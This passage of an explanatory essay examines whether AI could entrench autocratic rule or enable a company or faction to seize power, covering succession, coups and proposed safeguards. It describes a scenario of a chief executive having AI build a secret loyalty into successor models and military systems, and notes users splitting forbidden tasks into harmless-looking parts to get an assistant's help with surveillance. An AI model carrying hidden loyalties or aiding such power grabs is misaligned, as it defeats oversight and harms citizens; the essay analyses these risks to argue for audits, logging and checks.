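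Studies of firewalls and cameras don't show whether these tools make a government's rule permanent. Their one relevant finding is that many governments buy the equipment abroad. Outsiders have less influence than that dependence suggests, because another supplier can step in, as Geedge did in Pakistan.

### When the leader dies

Caplan thinks succession is the key to how long totalitarian rule lasts. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao. Both ruling parties survived, but their aims changed. A regime can therefore be entrenched without locking in its founder's aims.

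Finnveden and colleagues think AI could preserve the aims as well, because an AI system doesn't age and its owners can restore it from a copy. Before an important decision, the state could start a fresh copy that hadn't had a chance to drift from its original values. Or it could put the question to many systems with slightly different histories and take a majority vote.

A vote can't correct a mistake that most of the systems share. Kim and colleagues found that different companies' models share many mistakes, and copies of one model would presumably be even more alike. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that voting would remove drift that is effectively random. For other kinds of drift, they suggest that a cautious state could keep its AI systems away from unsettling questions, or even halt progress in philosophy and technology. A state that halted its own technology would have to be sure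 that no rival was still advancing.

An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. This does little to weaken Caplan's argument, because something else usually removes a dictator before old age does. If AI cut those other risks to 0.07 per cent a year, nearly every ruler would die in office, and succession would be one of the few dangers left.

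Nobody has tested whether an AI system would keep to its instructions for decades, let alone centuries. Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, published on Cold Takes, he lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

### Whether evidence from weaker AI carries over

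Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that false alarms, evasion and distorted data put a perfect police state "mathematically out of reach", even with better AI. Carrozza and colleagues add that surveillance may itself reduce public trust, which autocracies also need. Pan reminded Truex that China had mass surveillance and preventive repression long before generative AI, and that social media mostly did not bring down dictators, though people once expected it to.

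Someone who shares Amodei's view can answer that nearly all of the evidence comes from keyword lists, face-matching software and small language models, and that stronger AI might raise far fewer false alarms. The objection that officials distort the data applies only as long as there are officials. If AI replaced them, the ruler would receive fewer false reports, so this objection partly assumes that the claim about enforcers is wrong.

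Whether citizens could keep adapting depends on who has the AI. Amodei thinks defences against these tools would require comparably powerful AI, which ordinary people would not have. Pan and Roberts are more hopeful. Pan points to the Chinese models that people can download and alter. Roberts suggests that a few people could use AI agents to search millions of government documents for corruption, which once required an organisation that the state could shut down. But a model on a private computer may not be much of a defence against a government with data centres.

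Older findings about incentives should last longer than those about how well the technology works. A filter's error rate from 2020 is a poor guide to the filters of 2030. But companies censor less than they are told to, soldiers sometimes refuse to shoot, and most people don't look for banned news, and these patterns should hold for as long as people remain in those roles. The reply removes a reason for confidence that stronger AI won't make rule permanent, but it provides no evidence that stronger AI will.

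### A company or faction in a democracy

A group that does not yet hold power has to take over before the survival calculation applies, so its chance of taking over should be estimated first. Davidson and colleagues count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. AI soldiers might not share that loyalty, because they would have whatever loyalties their makers gave them.

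A faction led by a head of state starts with legal authority over the army and the civil service. Davidson and colleagues imagine a country that rushes military robots into service during a crisis, having trained them to obey both the law and the president without specifying which takes priority. Governments also have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff. Even before a coup, cheap AI labour could let a leader enforce minor laws only against his opponents.

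Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* (2025), for example, argues that the plans of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, were more about consolidating power than helping the public. It adds that another administration could put the same AI technology to better use.

Elections are still a serious obstacle for such a faction. Feldstein and Joshi attribute the defeat of Hungary's powerful incumbent partly to the exposure of corruption and to new channels outside the media he controlled. Information that escapes control evidently matters more where people can vote on what they learn.

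An AI company starts with no army or legal authority, and Amodei, who runs one, thinks much of what it would need to do would be illegal or at least very suspicious. But it has data centres, expertise and daily contact with millions of users. Davidson and colleagues describe a chief executive who replaces his engineers with obedient AI systems and has them build a secret loyalty into the next model. That model passes the loyalty on to later models, and eventually the armed forces buy a system that contains it. The company could instead hack autonomous weapons the state already owns, or build its own in automated factories.

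Any of these plots would be hard to keep secret today, because too many employees would have to know. Replacing employees with AI removes people who might object, just as replacing soldiers does for a dictator. Rival companies can limit a company's power as foreign powers can limit a dictator's. If several companies have AI of similar strength, each can check what the others build, but a company far in the lead might be the only one able to inspect its own work. These scenarios require AI well beyond that of early 2025, and most also require armed forces that have deployed fully autonomous weapons.

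Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that AGI could make the state too strong for its citizens, or too weak to control private groups that have AGI themselves. These dangers call for different precautions, because a rule that kept AI away from governments but left companies alone would reduce the first and increase the second.

### Safeguards

Most of the proposals would prevent anyone from commanding a large AI workforce alone. Davidson and colleagues want orders to military AI to pass through several officers, or to need approval from several senior officials, possibly with a judge's veto. This would restore some of the chances to refuse that automation removes. In the arrest example, bringing back two officials lowers the order's chance of getting through from 86 to 77 per cent, provided they are free to block it. Nagawa therefore wants to update the laws that protect civil servants.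 Her account would also support a limit on merging officials' records, since much of the danger comes from combining them.

There is also a case for human discretion in ordinary government. In an interview with ECPS, Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos warns that automated offices would handle average cases efficiently but put minorities and people with unusual circumstances at a disadvantage.

Developers could also train AI to refuse unlawful orders, but laws are often unclear, especially in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court may disagree about what is legal. A user can also split a forbidden task into parts that look harmless, as the people building surveillance systems with Claude did. Davidson and colleagues therefore want companies to keep logs and have people review them for patterns that aren't visible in any single conversation.

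To find secret loyalties, independent auditors would need access to a model's internals, its training data and preferably its training code. Governments could require this access in their contracts, which a chief executive can't change alone. They could also buy military AI from several unconnected suppliers, so that one compromised model would not control every weapon.

Sharing powerful AI with legislators, courts and auditors would help them check whoever controls it, but some abilities, such as advanced hacking, are dangerous to share. Governments may therefore put all development into one secure national project. Davidson and colleagues advise against such a project unless it is needed to reduce other risks, because it would give a few officials exclusive access.

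Amodei would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright. He points out that the US government could probably record conversations in public places without violating the Constitution. This mattered little when nobody could listen to them all, but AI could use the recordings to infer most citizens' loyalties. He would support new legislation and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

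Laws depend on someone to enforce them. Roberts told Truex that AI is no substitute for elections, the rule of law or the separation of powers. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) likewise argue that even the best-designed AI agents will not protect a democracy whose institutions and civic habits are failing.

The timing of safeguards also matters. Carrozza and colleagues warn that once a government has connected a facial-recognition network to its national identity database, the network is hard to remove, whoever governs next. Davidson and colleagues expect that some leaders would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so safeguards adopted early could prevent attempts that nobody has yet planned. A leader determined to seize power, however, might cancel many safeguards.

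Amodei's main foreign policy proposal is to stop selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, which he thinks is several years behind in producing them. His company competes with Chinese developers, so he also has a commercial interest in this. He wants democracies to have enough AI to contain autocracies, but that would give democratic leaders many of the tools he fears. An international ban on the worst uses would carry less of that risk, but governments would have to enforce it. If they did so by handing power to a single world authority, they would create what Caplan considers the greatest political danger.
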